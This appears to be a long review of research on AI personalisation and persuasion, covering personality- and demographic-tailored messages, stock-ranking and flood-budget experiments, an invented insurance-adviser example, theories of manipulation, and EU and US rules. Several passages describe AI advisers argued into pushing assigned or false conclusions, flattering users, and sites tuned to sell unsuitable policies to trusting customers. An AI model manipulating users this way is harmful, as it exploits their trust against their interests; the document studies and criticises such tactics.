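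Researchers use "personalisation" to mean three things. Suppose a company's chatbot recommends a pension fund. It could match its style to the customer's personality, with exclamation marks for an outgoing person and calm, short sentences for a reserved one. It could frame its arguments around the customer's values or background, for example by stressing steady returns to someone who values security. Or the company could give the chatbot demographic data, such as age and education, without telling it how to use them. Matching style to personality relies on traits in the Big Five sense. Values are also fairly stable psychological characteristics, but a person's job or income isn't a trait.

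### Advertisements matched to personality

The idea became notorious through Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Its method was to deduce people's traits from their online behaviour and write messages to match. According to *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, its chief executive promoted the company's supposed success at swaying voters by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities, but this sales pitch is poor evidence that the method worked. The company closed in 2018 after investigations in several countries.

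Sandra Matz and colleagues provided better evidence with a Facebook field experiment on more than 3.5 million people. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* reports that they predicted users' personality, mainly extraversion and openness, and tailored advertisements to it. The matched advertisements brought more clicks and purchases.

The main criticism is that the people who saw the matched advertisements may have differed from those who saw the others. Researchers can assign people to messages at random in a laboratory, but on a social media platform an algorithm chooses the viewers. According to *Independently testing prosocial interventions*, researchers may therefore be unable to assume random assignment. If the algorithm happened to show the matched advertisements to keener shoppers, sales would rise even if matching had no effect. In *Ad-based social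 media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*, the researchers' own checks suggested that Facebook's owner, Meta, had not distributed their advertisements at random. That was a different experiment, so it doesn't show how much such a bias affected the personality-matched advertisements.

Language models have since made tailored messages easier to write and to test under controlled conditions. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages that matched people's psychological profiles. Across four studies with 1,788 participants, these messages were significantly more influential than non-personalised ones. The topics included exercise, environmental protection and donations to charity, according to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026).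 In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) likewise found that political advertisements were more persuasive when they matched people's openness.

These results are the best evidence that knowing people's psychological traits helps a persuader. But they concern single messages, whereas people usually have conversations with an AI adviser. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) covered only one study that explicitly tested personalisation.

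### Demographic data in debates

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested conversations, but with demographic data instead of personality scores. In the study, 900 people debated propositions online for about ten minutes, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

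Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate. The table compares the odds that they agreed more with their opponent afterward, using debates with an uninformed human as the baseline.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with demographic data | +81% | +26% to +161% |
| GPT-4 without the data | +22% | −16% to +77% |
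| Human with the data | −16% | −42% to +23% |

The 81 per cent figure includes both GPT-4's advantage over a human and the advantage of having the data. Dividing the estimate for GPT-4 with the data by the estimate without it (1.81 ÷ 1.22) implies that the data alone raised GPT-4's odds by about 49 per cent. That difference was only just significant (p = 0.04), and about 150 people debated each version of GPT-4.

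It is unclear how GPT-4 used the data. Salvi and colleagues found that its arguments were similar with and without the data on measures such as analytical language and emotional tone. The prompt that supplied the data also included an instruction to use them to be more convincing, so the instruction itself may have contributed.

People tended to be more convinced of the side they had argued for after debating every opponent except the informed GPT-4. Part of the benefit of giving GPT-4 personal data came from avoiding this backlash, so an adviser might gain less from the same data if its users haven't just spent ten minutes defending the opposite view.

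Much larger studies of political persuasion found little benefit from personalisation. In 2024, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found no advantage in having a language model tailor messages to individual readers. Hackenburg and other colleagues then tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Personalisation was again ineffective, according to the literature review in *Personalized to Persuade*. Rahman and colleagues report that further training and better prompts made more difference, and that relevant facts and evidence were central to persuasion.

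With so many participants, the researchers would probably have detected an effect as large as the one in the debates. A small benefit could still exist, and its size might vary by setting. But the estimate from the debates is probably too high, as statistically significant results from small experiments tend to be.

Some of the apparent support for personalisation comes from experiments that had no untailored chatbot for comparison. *Personalized to Persuade* gives two examples. Hause Lin and colleagues ran three experiments in which every chatbot adapted to the participant's political preferences, and personalisation looked like the most effective strategy. When they ran a fourth in which some people got untailored answers, they found no significant difference. Thomas Costello and colleagues used conversations with an AI to reduce belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the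 effect lasted two months. But the AI tailored every conversation, so nobody knows whether untailored ones would have worked as well.

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), each participant read six short appeals for cancer charities and could divide a real ten-cent bonus among the charities or keep it. The appeals were matched, mismatched or generic. Matched appeals addressed people of the participant's age group, gender, political leaning and religiosity. Mismatched appeals addressed people with the opposite traits, so an older, religious, right-leaning man might see an appeal for young, non-religious, left-leaning women.

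In the first experiment, with 658 people, mismatched appeals did worse than generic ones. Matched appeals did better than generic ones only in the second experiment, with 642 people. The result for mismatched appeals matters to a persuader who has to guess a person's characteristics, although few guesses would be wrong about all four.

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz explain the disappointing results with demographic data by arguing that a demographic fact should make a message more persuasive only if it matters to the person. A man of 50 may not care about being 50, but he probably cares about his moral values. Messages tailored to psychological characteristics should therefore be more persuasive than those tailored to demographics. Testing this requires an experiment that separates different kinds of information about the same people.

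### An adviser that used people's circumstances

Rahman and colleagues separated the style of an argument from its framing. They asked 240 people who had invested before to rank three anonymised drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with an assistant based on GPT-5.4, and then rank them again. The researchers had chosen real companies with similar prospects, so people could defend any order.

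The researchers assigned the assistant a ranking to argue for in advance, and they used each of the six possible orders equally often. The assistant followed the same stages of argument and used the same evidence whether or not it personalised.

For half of the participants, the assistant matched its style to their scores on a 20-item Big Five questionnaire, adjusting its reply length, punctuation, tone and hedging. For instance, very extraverted people got enthusiastic messages with exclamation marks. The other half of the participants got plain sentences in a flat tone.

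Separately, half of the participants got arguments framed around their background and values. The assistant knew their age group, gender, ethnicity, education, occupation, location, income, household and personal values, and it had to tie every reply to at least one fact about the participant's life. For example, it used income and household to explain what was at stake, and age to discuss how long they might hold the shares.

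The published totals imply that these shares of participants changed their ranking:

| | Flat style | Style matched to personality |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments without personal framing | 27% | 43% |
| Arguments framed by background and values | 55% | 63% |

Across both styles, personal framing raised the share of people who changed their minds from 35.0 to 59.2 per cent. Matching the style raised it from 40.8 to 53.3 per cent (p = 0.044), but this effect was no longer significant after correction for the number of outcomes. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about zero to 25 percentage points, so a substantial effect remains possible.

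However, people can change a ranking without moving towards the one the AI recommends. Rahman and colleagues measured the distance between each person's ranking and the AI's by adding up how many places apart the two put each company. The total could be 0, 2 or 4, and it averaged 2.65 before the conversation. The average fell by 1.48 with personal framing and 0.98 without it, and by 1.22 with matched style and 1.25 without it. Matched style may have made some people reshuffle their rankings, but it didn't detectably move them towards the AI's.

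Comparing the two forms of personalisation isn't entirely fair, because the framing was much more noticeable. With the framing, participants' ratings of how far the assistant had tailored its advice to them rose from 3.39 to 5.57 on a seven-point scale. With the style, ratings of how well the assistant's way of communicating suited them rose only from 4.72 to 5.23. Nobody received a style meant for a different personality, so even a clear benefit from the style might have come from livelier writing rather than the match.

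The effect of framing also depended on how the researchers measured it. Before and after the conversation, participants rated how likely they were to invest in each company, from 0 to 100. The conversation shifted the gap between the AI's first and last choices by about 27 points in the AI's favour, both with and without personal framing. Rankings can change without a similar change in ratings, because a small change of opinion is enough to reorder three similar companies. Still, the lack of a framing effect on ratings is a reason to replicate the ranking result.

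Personal framing did not detectably change how people rated the assistant on seven measures, including trustworthiness, intelligence, likeability and quality of advice. It did make them feel more influenced (5.20 versus 4.46 out of 7), but they apparently didn't hold this against the assistant. A company that surveyed only users' trust and satisfaction would have missed the effect on their rankings.

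Earlier experiments also found that a system's style affected people's opinions of it more than their behavior. Rahman and colleagues describe work by Ruijten in which a dominant system was more persuasive but less liked. Matching the system's style to the user's personality made people like it more but didn't make it more persuasive. According to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), when chatbots asked for charitable donations, their personalities affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on giving.

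Matching an AI's style to a user's personality might matter more over time than in one conversation. Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, had 90 people judge messages from a program that encourages healthier behaviour. Their judgments were more strongly related to how many personality-matched messages they had seen overall than to whether a particular message was matched. The study didn't test whether anyone changed their behaviour.

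### An experiment in which the plain assistant did best

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Mert Yazan and colleagues told 407 people in the United Kingdom about Harborview, a fictional city that planned to build a flood barrier. Because the city was fictional, nobody could have a prior opinion about the project. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and participants answered both questions again.

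The assistant used the same counterarguments with everyone. In the tailored version, it said it would base its explanations on the person's occupation, field of study or hobbies, then used related analogies and terms. In the warm version, it added greetings, praise and emojis. It was equally warm to everyone, so the warmth wasn't matched to personality.

| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Initial approvers who then rejected the budget |
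|---|---|---|
| Neutral, untailored | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm, untailored | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56% |

The neutral, untailored assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. After adjustment for participants' characteristics, tailoring made the neutral assistant 7.6 points less persuasive (p = 0.025) and the warm one 4.1 points more persuasive, though the warm assistant's gain could easily be chance. Averaged over both tones, tailoring lowered persuasion by 1.7 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a 6.4-point loss to a 2.9-point gain.

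The results give no sign that this kind of tailoring helps, but they don't establish that it generally backfires. The harm depends on the assistant's tone, and a difference between four groups of about 100 people needs replication. The versions didn't differ detectably in how many people changed their decision. With every version, more than half of the people who had approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant.

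Yazan and colleagues suggest that tailoring may have diluted the arguments. Tailoring added about 21 words to answers that averaged 98, and the extra words weren't about the budget. But it lengthened the warm answers by the same amount without making them less persuasive, so length can't be the whole explanation. References to a person's hobbies may also seem odd from an assistant that is otherwise cold.

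### Why one kind of framing worked and the other didn't

The two experiments used the same language model, and in both the assistant mentioned facts about the person's life. The results most plausibly differed because those facts were relevant to the decision in only one experiment. Age, income and household affect how much risk an investor can take and how long they can wait for returns. Being an accountant or gardening as a hobby has no bearing on whether experts have overestimated the cost of a flood barrier.

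A 2026 study by Yang, Kagawa and Baba, cited in *Personalized to Persuade*, also supports this account. Explanations that matched users' own criteria for a decision raised agreement with an AI's advice in two of three tasks. Matching the criteria changed which reasons the AI emphasised, as the framing did in the stock experiment, whereas an analogy to someone's hobby only changes how the AI explains a reason.

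Better advice can't explain the stock results, because the assistant's ranking had nothing to do with the participant. A 60-year-old was equally likely to hear a case for any of the six orders, each presented in terms of retirement, income or whatever else was in the profile. This framing made an arbitrary recommendation seem to suit the participant. Outside the experiment, an adviser who considers a client's age and income may be giving better advice.

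The experiments differed in other ways that could matter. Investors chose stocks for themselves, although without real money, while the flood budget affected only a fictional city. With or without personal framing, the stock assistant knew each person's first ranking and reasons, so it could point out the risks of their favourite company. The flood assistant didn't know what participants had decided. Tailoring also had less room to increase persuasion in the flood experiment, where the plain assistant changed the minds of 60 per cent of those who had approved the budget. The plain stock assistant led only 27 per cent of people to change their ranking.

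Researchers could test the explanation by swapping the methods. They could frame the flood budget around whichever a person puts first, security or low spending, and explain the stocks with analogies to the person's hobbies. If relevance matters, the flood budget framing should persuade people more than an untailored argument would, but the hobby analogies should not.

### Are some people easier to persuade?

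A manipulator could also use traits to choose whom to approach, without changing the message. This would work only if traits predict who gives in. In Harborview, none of the Big Five predicted how much a person's confidence in the experts fell. More agreeable people were less likely to end up rejecting the budget (p = 0.03), perhaps because they preferred to side with the experts. But this was the only significant result in ten tests, so it could easily be due to chance.

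Need for cognition is a better candidate. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Cameron Jones and colleagues had people discuss questions about science, logic and probability with an AI adviser that argued for assigned answers. In one experiment, the adviser was either right on all of the first four questions or wrong on all of them. It then argued for a false answer to a fifth question, which the participant had already answered correctly and with high confidence.

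| | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers shown after each conversation | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
| No correct answers shown | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

When participants got no feedback, an adviser that had been wrong every time still persuaded nearly half of them to give up a correct answer. Participants with a higher need for cognition gave in somewhat less often. If the drop described earlier, about four percentage points per standard deviation, applied equally to the always-wrong adviser, someone one standard deviation above average would give in about 44 per cent of the time instead of 48. Showing participants the correct answers reduced the rate much more, to 21 per cent.

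Even this small benefit may not protect against wrong advice in particular. Jones and colleagues pooled true and false advice when they analysed the trait, and didn't report whether it mattered more when the adviser was wrong. People who enjoy thinking may be harder to persuade whether the advice is right or wrong.

The trait would also do little to help a persuader choose victims. People in the lower half of a bell curve average about 0.8 standard deviations below the mean, so approaching only them would raise the persuader's success rate by about three percentage points.

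The evidence on subject knowledge is mixed. People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade. In the stock experiment, inexperienced investors felt more influenced than experienced ones (5.14 against 4.29 out of 7). They also changed their rankings more often (52 against 39 per cent), though this difference wasn't significant after correction. Personal framing did not reliably affect inexperienced investors more than experienced ones.

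Some tactics associated with successful persuasion don't require a profile of the user. In the conversations Jones and colleagues studied, the odds of success were about 55 per cent higher when the AI flattered the participant. Asking about the person's experiences or hobbies had no reliable link with success. These are correlations, and the AI may have flattered people who were already starting to agree. But the link with flattery remained when the researchers looked only at the AI's first message and controlled for how the participant had opened the conversation.

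### How much comes from traits?

The stock experiment comes closest to directly comparing personality with other information about the user. Matching the AI's style to users' Big Five traits changed their movement towards its ranking by −0.03 places (95 per cent confidence interval roughly −0.4 to 0.4). Framing arguments around their background and values added 0.5 places (roughly 0.1 to 0.9). The best estimate is therefore that all of the gain came from background and values. However, the intervals are wide enough that matching style could have up to about three quarters of the estimated effect of framing.

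Some of the other information was related to traits. The framing drew on personal values as well as on facts such as occupation and income, and Rahman and colleagues can't say which of these persuaded people. In the debates, GPT-4 received no psychological scores, so any persuasiveness it gained came from six demographic facts. Matz and colleagues' studies remain the main evidence that psychological profiles themselves can make messages more persuasive.

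These results are compatible if knowing a trait helps mainly by showing which reasons a person will care about. An argument for exercise could stress meeting people to an extravert and quiet time alone to an introvert, which changes the content of the argument, not only its tone. But an AI can often learn what someone cares about from their job, their savings goal or the objection they have just typed, without a personality test.

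None of these experiments tailored an AI's arguments to users' trust propensity or need for cognition, so there is no direct evidence that scores collected to calibrate users' trust would help anyone write more persuasive messages for those users.

Researchers could measure how much of the increase in persuasion comes from traits by repeating the stock experiment with separate groups, each using an assistant tailored to users' values, their practical circumstances or irrelevant personal facts. They would also need groups with mismatched versions of each and a group with an untailored assistant. If values and circumstances each accounted for half of the original increase in changed rankings, or about 12 percentage points, the experiment would need roughly 260 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting either effect.

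## When does tailoring become manipulation, and what can prevent it?

Anyone with a trust score collected to help a user catch an AI's mistakes can also use it to get the user to accept those mistakes. The profile, explanations and friction can be the same in both cases. The difference is whether the system maximises appropriate reliance or simply acceptance.

### One profile, two aims

Suppose an insurance website has an AI adviser that recommends policies. The company knows from a questionnaire that Ada tends to trust such advice and Ben doesn't. The site can show the recommendation alone, add friction by first asking customers to list what they need covered, or add a fluent explanation of why the policy suits them.

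The table gives invented results for 100 customers like Ada and 100 like Ben. The recommended policy suits 70 people in each group. A decision is right if the customer accepts a suitable policy or rejects an unsuitable one.

| | Suitable policies accepted | Unsuitable policies accepted | Total accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, recommendation alone | 66 | 26 | 92 | 70 |
| Ada, friction | 63 | 12 | 75 | 81 |
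| Ada, supporting explanation | 69 | 29 | 98 | 70 |
| Ben, recommendation alone | 35 | 15 | 50 | 50 |
| Ben, friction | 30 | 8 | 38 | 52 |
| Ben, supporting explanation | 60 | 22 | 82 | 68 |

A company that wants its customers to decide well would give Ada friction, but one that earns a commission on every sale would give her the explanation. Customers buy 23 more policies with the explanation than with friction, and 17 of those 23 don't suit the people who buy them.

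Both companies would show Ben the explanation, so an inspector who saw only his screen couldn't tell which aim the company had. The two aims conflict mainly when trusting users get bad recommendations, so an inspector should look at those cases.

Changing a system's aim may take only one line of code. The reinforcement learning system that chose help according to need for cognition was rewarded whenever a user answered correctly. If it had instead been rewarded whenever a user accepted its recommendation, it could have learned from the same data how to make each group more compliant. This can also happen without anyone planning it. If a company tests several screens and automatically keeps whichever sells most, it will end up giving Ada the explanation.

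### Manipulation as hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily notice it by thinking about why they chose as they did. Manipulation differs from rational persuasion, which offers reasons that people can weigh, and from coercion, which openly takes away their other acceptable options. Deception is a form of manipulation because it covertly steers people through false beliefs.

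Nudges, which influence people by changing how a choice is presented, can be manipulative, but aren't always. Susser and colleagues don't consider nutrition labels manipulative, because the labels are open and help people make informed decisions. Placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, because it works through a bias that customers don't notice. It may still be justified if the benefit is large enough.

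Extra friction for a trusting user passes this test fairly easily. Ada can see that the site is asking her to list her needs, and the request makes her think more. She can't see that the site chose this step because of her trust score, but the hidden part doesn't exploit a weakness. The friction fails the test if the site puts the extra steps in front of the button for declining the policy. Ada might then give up and accept, without suspecting that other customers can decline with one click.

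A reassuring explanation that only Ben receives is harder to judge. It gives him reasons he can weigh, but he doesn't know how the site selected them. He may take it for a fair summary when the site has left out the policy's drawbacks because he is suspicious. The explanation corrects an unfounded doubt if the policy suits him, but if it doesn't, the site is taking advantage of what he can't see. In the invented results, the explanation led customers like Ben to buy 25 more suitable policies and seven more unsuitable ones. A link to the drawbacks would remove most of the hidden influence, though it might also make the explanation less effective.

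Withholding advice is the kind of tailoring users are least likely to notice. In the experiments on need for cognition, the policy for accuracy mostly withheld advice when the AI was wrong, which helped people. But users may misinterpret the missing advice. A doctor who is used to seeing warnings beside suspicious moles could take a missing warning as reassurance, when the program was too uncertain to advise. If the designer foresaw this and didn't tell users, the design comes close to deception. A short notice that the program isn't confident enough to give advice would prevent the misunderstanding.

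The definition fits automated testing less well. When trial and error shows that fluent explanations sell more policies to trusting people, it is unclear who intended to exploit them. A company that sees the results and keeps the design arguably intends the exploitation, but one that never checks the results could fall outside the definition.

### Is well-meant tailoring also manipulative?

A designer who only wants people to make better decisions can still influence them covertly. Susser and colleagues argue that covert influence does harm even when it helps people reach their own goals, because it interferes with how they decide. They imagine someone who is happy that a lifelong bad habit has suddenly disappeared, but confused and suspicious about the cause. Similarly, a doctor whose program quietly adjusts its warnings to her personality may make fewer mistakes without understanding why,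 which would leave her poorly prepared for a hospital that uses a different program.

Susser and colleagues accept that a large enough benefit can outweigh this harm, for example when manipulation is the only way to save someone's life, but they expect such cases to be rare. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their article, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether a particular technology reduces autonomy. Even if that is right, users may reasonably object to a system that steers them without their knowledge.

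Paternalism is a separate problem from manipulation because it can be completely open. Ada may know that she accepts some bad advice and still prefer to save time. That could be sensible when she is insuring a cheap suitcase. A designer who forces her to list her needs first replaces her judgment of what is worth her time with the company's.

Consent partly answers the objection. If Ada agrees in advance that the system may slow her down when she seems likely to accept bad advice, the delay is like an alarm clock she set herself. But she would have to know what she was agreeing to and be able to change her mind. Consent is weaker at work, where a nurse may feel unable to refuse a personality questionnaire from her employer. A system may also infer traits from old chats without the user's consent.

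A useful test is whether the designer could explain the tailoring to the user and it would still work. "We ask you to answer first because people with scores like yours tend to accept more wrong advice" might annoy Ada, but answering first would still work. "We left out the drawbacks because you seemed hard to convince" would probably lose the sale. The first explanation would also have to be true, and the evidence that trust propensity predicts over-reliance is weak.

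The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who helped popularise nudging, has asked how much a designer would have to reveal before an influence stops being hidden. A plausible answer is that people need to be roughly right about what the influence is for. By that standard, a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets doesn't have to explain the psychology of fear, because smokers correctly assume that the pictures are meant to discourage them. A red warning that depends partly on the user's personality wouldn't meet the standard.

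The third reply is that tailoring for accuracy gives people truer beliefs and so makes them better able to decide for themselves. This is a good defence of a display that corrects a misunderstanding, but not of one that misstates a probability to improve the average decision. The charge of paternalism also remains, because the reply depends on the assumption that users value accuracy more than time. Letting users skip the friction would help with that, although those most likely to skip it may be the ones it was meant for.

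### What European law prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. They began to apply on 2 February 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

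Personality is not on the list in Article 5(1)(b), so a company that singles out people with high trust propensity doesn't breach this ban unless it also exploits something like old age or poverty. A severe anxiety disorder might count as a disability, but a high neuroticism score on a questionnaire probably wouldn't.

Article 5(1)(a) protects people whatever their traits. One example in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) is personalised manipulation, where a system tailors highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data and causes significant harm. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* points out that the guidelines are non-binding. The ban also requires significant harm, which excludes a lot of ordinary selling. It is unlikely to help Ada if she pays a few euros too much each month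 for a policy she doesn't need.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the profile itself. It defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their preferences, reliability or behaviour. Estimating a user's trust propensity from their chats fits that definition. The company must have a legal basis for making the estimate, tell users about it, and give them access to their data on request.

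The GDPR gives extra protection to some kinds of data, including health, religion and political opinions, but not personality. It also restricts decisions made solely by automated means, but only when they have legal or similarly significant effects, and choosing which of two explanations to show a user seldom does. The most useful rule here is purpose limitation, which bars a company that collects trust scores to reduce over-reliance from reusing them for an incompatible purpose. Making customers easier to sell to is hard to reconcile with the original aim. The rule protects users much less if the company describes its purpose from the start as "improving your experience" and regulators accept this as specific enough.

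EU consumer law comes closest to protecting a personality trait. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the main EU law on unfair selling, lists credulity as a source of vulnerability alongside age and infirmity. When a practice targets such consumers, authorities can judge its fairness by its effect on them instead of on the average consumer. Credulity differs from trust propensity, though. In the 1993 complacency experiment, people who tended to trust automation detected more of its failures than others did. A regulator would have to show that the targeted consumers were easily misled, and a high trust score alone wouldn't prove that.

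### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed replacing this directive with a regulation called the Digital Fairness Act. It is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council still have to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force, according to an analysis on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

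Article 10 of the proposal would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. It would apply to every business with an online interface for consumers, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover for some widespread infringements. Since the article as described has no threshold of significant harm, it would cover Ada's unsuitable policy more easily than the AI Act does. It wouldn't cover a hospital's diagnostic program, because doctors use it as professionals, not consumers.

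The proposal keeps credulity in the definition of vulnerability and adds "any specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair a person's judgment. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make people vulnerable, not just belonging to a category such as the elderly or disabled.

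*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) is more critical. Exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure, and companies can infer these states from behaviour and adapt to them. A bad night's sleep probably wouldn't be grave enough to meet the new definition. An AI adviser that detected tiredness in a customer's messages could therefore exploit a weakness that this part of the law doesn't cover, though the general ban on manipulative interfaces might still apply.

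The rules on profiling are narrower. Article 12 would ban targeting advertisements through profiling when a company uses data specially protected under the GDPR or is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor. The Commission's impact assessment favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that Article 12 doesn't include it. Article 12 would still allow an advertisement matched to extraversion.

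### American states and the developers' own rules

American state laws give personality data some protection, but don't generally prohibit using it to persuade people. California's Consumer Privacy Act treats inferences about a person's psychological trends and predispositions as personal information, so residents can ask large companies to disclose or delete them. The Act also doesn't recognise consent obtained through "dark patterns", interfaces that undermine people's choices. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans AI systems intended to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. Neither law prevents an insurer from fitting a truthful sales message to a customer's personality.

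Some AI developers have published stricter standards for their models. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, requires them to influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases. It treats influence that a model wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign, much like the disclosure test above. It also forbids the models from psychologically manipulating users against their own interests, even if the company deploying them asks for it. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, forbids a model from steering users towards its own agenda by manipulating them, hiding relevant facts or emphasizing facts selectively. It allows general political persuasion but not content that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate their political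 views.

These rules leave much of the tailoring outside the model's control. The insurance company decides who sees friction, which explanations appear on the screen and how many clicks it takes to decline. A model may write an honest list of advantages for one screen and an honest list of drawbacks for another, but have no information showing that Ben sees only the first.

A rule against false or irrational arguments may also allow an assistant to use personal framing to promote a conclusion it was assigned. In the stock-ranking experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the assistant made an arbitrary recommendation sound suitable without inventing any evidence.

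### Does it help to tell people?

The simplest safeguard is a notice that the AI has personalised its advice, but people can recognise personalisation and still be influenced by it, as participants in the stock experiment were. Rahman and colleagues describe three earlier experiments in which notices did not eliminate the AI's influence. Researchers told people in one experiment that a language model had written a message to suit their personality, labelled policy messages as AI-generated in another, and warned people in the third that a writing assistant was biased. Carrella and colleagues found that warnings also failed to eliminate the effect of personalised political advertisements.

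Notices may still weaken an effect without eliminating it. The stock experiment can't settle this, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to notice the personalisation. But its results suggest that doubting the AI's advice offers limited protection. People whose first ranking was further from the AI's judged its advice less correct, but there was no sign that they moved a smaller share of the way towards its ranking.

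Susser and colleagues argue that to resist manipulation, people need to know who is manipulating them, how and why. Rahman and colleagues suggest that an adviser should show what outcome it is arguing for, whose interests that outcome serves, and which personal facts changed its arguments. On the insurance site, the notice could say that the company earns a commission on this policy and that the adviser stressed the low monthly price because the customer had mentioned a tight budget. It could also offer the same advice without personalisation. The researchers haven't tested these ideas, so nobody knows whether people would read such notices or decide differently because of them.

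### Giving users control

Rahman and colleagues also propose letting users inspect, correct and remove the information that shapes an AI's advice. This should work best for facts. A user can easily see that the system has the wrong job or an old savings goal. A trust propensity score of 3.9 out of 5 is much harder to check, and a user who dislikes friction could lower it. The profile would also have to list the inferences the system acts on, since a page showing only age and occupation could omit the estimate that matters.

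Users could also choose the AI's style themselves. Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, gave 60 people a chatbot with eight sliders for qualities such as vibrancy, decency and subservience. Participants talked to it about stress, a nightmare and a leadership problem, and could adjust one slider after each exchange. Their average trust rating was 3.57 for automated systems in general before the study and 3.85 for the chatbot afterwards.

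This doesn't show that the sliders increased trust, because nobody used the same chatbot without them. People may also trust a chatbot more than automation in general after a pleasant conversation with it. A quarter of the participants said the sliders had little effect, and one found it hard to imagine what all the settings would do together. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues didn't measure whether people could tell good advice from bad, so any increase in trust could have contributed to over-reliance.

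Style controls would be a limited defence, because only personal framing had a clear effect on rankings in the stock experiment. A user who sets the tone to "blunt" may feel in control while the system keeps choosing arguments based on their income and values. A setting that turns off personal framing would be more useful.

It also matters whether tailoring is on by default. For addictive features such as autoplay, the proposed Digital Fairness Act would mostly require companies to provide an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that this leaves people to protect themselves, and compares it to cookie banners, which companies made hard to navigate. The Commission considered switching the features off by default but rejected this, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Domínguez de Olazábal's objection also applies to personality profiles. People who trust a system readily seem unlikely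 to search its settings for a way to stop it from using their trust, so the profile should stay off until they turn it on.

### Limiting what the system knows

A company can't misuse data it doesn't have. Susser and colleagues therefore recommend curbing the collection of personal data and being sceptical when companies give "personalisation" as a reason for collecting it. A calibration system could keep the trust score on the user's device, so that the sales department couldn't look it up. It could also use the score only to choose between approved screens, and delete it when the user closes the account.

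Tailoring an interface to users' task behaviour instead of their personality would reduce some of the risk. A record that a doctor too often accepts an AI's diagnoses of one kind of mole is useful for improving her next diagnosis but of little use for selling her a holiday. A personality score could, at least in principle, help with both. Behaviour also usually predicts reliance better than personality does, so a designer may be able to protect privacy without losing much accuracy.

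But behaviour can reveal more than a trait does within the task where the system records it. Anyone with a log of when Ada gives in to the insurance adviser can see how to sell her insurance. Friction can add to the problem, because an adviser that asks users to answer first learns their starting position and perhaps their reasons. Rahman and colleagues point out that this information is valuable to a persuader. Limits on how data is used and stored should therefore cover these answers as well as questionnaire scores. Deleting records after a few weeks would do little harm to calibration, because people's reliance changes with time pressure and experience, which makes old records less useful.

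### Auditing decisions instead of acceptance

An audit could show whether the company is using its remaining data to help its customers, which limits on data can't show. For the insurance site, independent experts would decide which recommendations suited a sample of customers. The auditor would then compare how often trusting and wary customers accepted suitable and unsuitable recommendations with each screen. In the invented results for Ada, the supporting explanation looks best if the auditor counts only total acceptances (98, against 75 with friction). But those totals include 29 of the 30 unsuitable policies with the explanation, and 12 with friction.

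Satisfaction surveys could easily miss this, so Rahman and colleagues recommend reporting changes in decisions alongside ratings of trust and quality.

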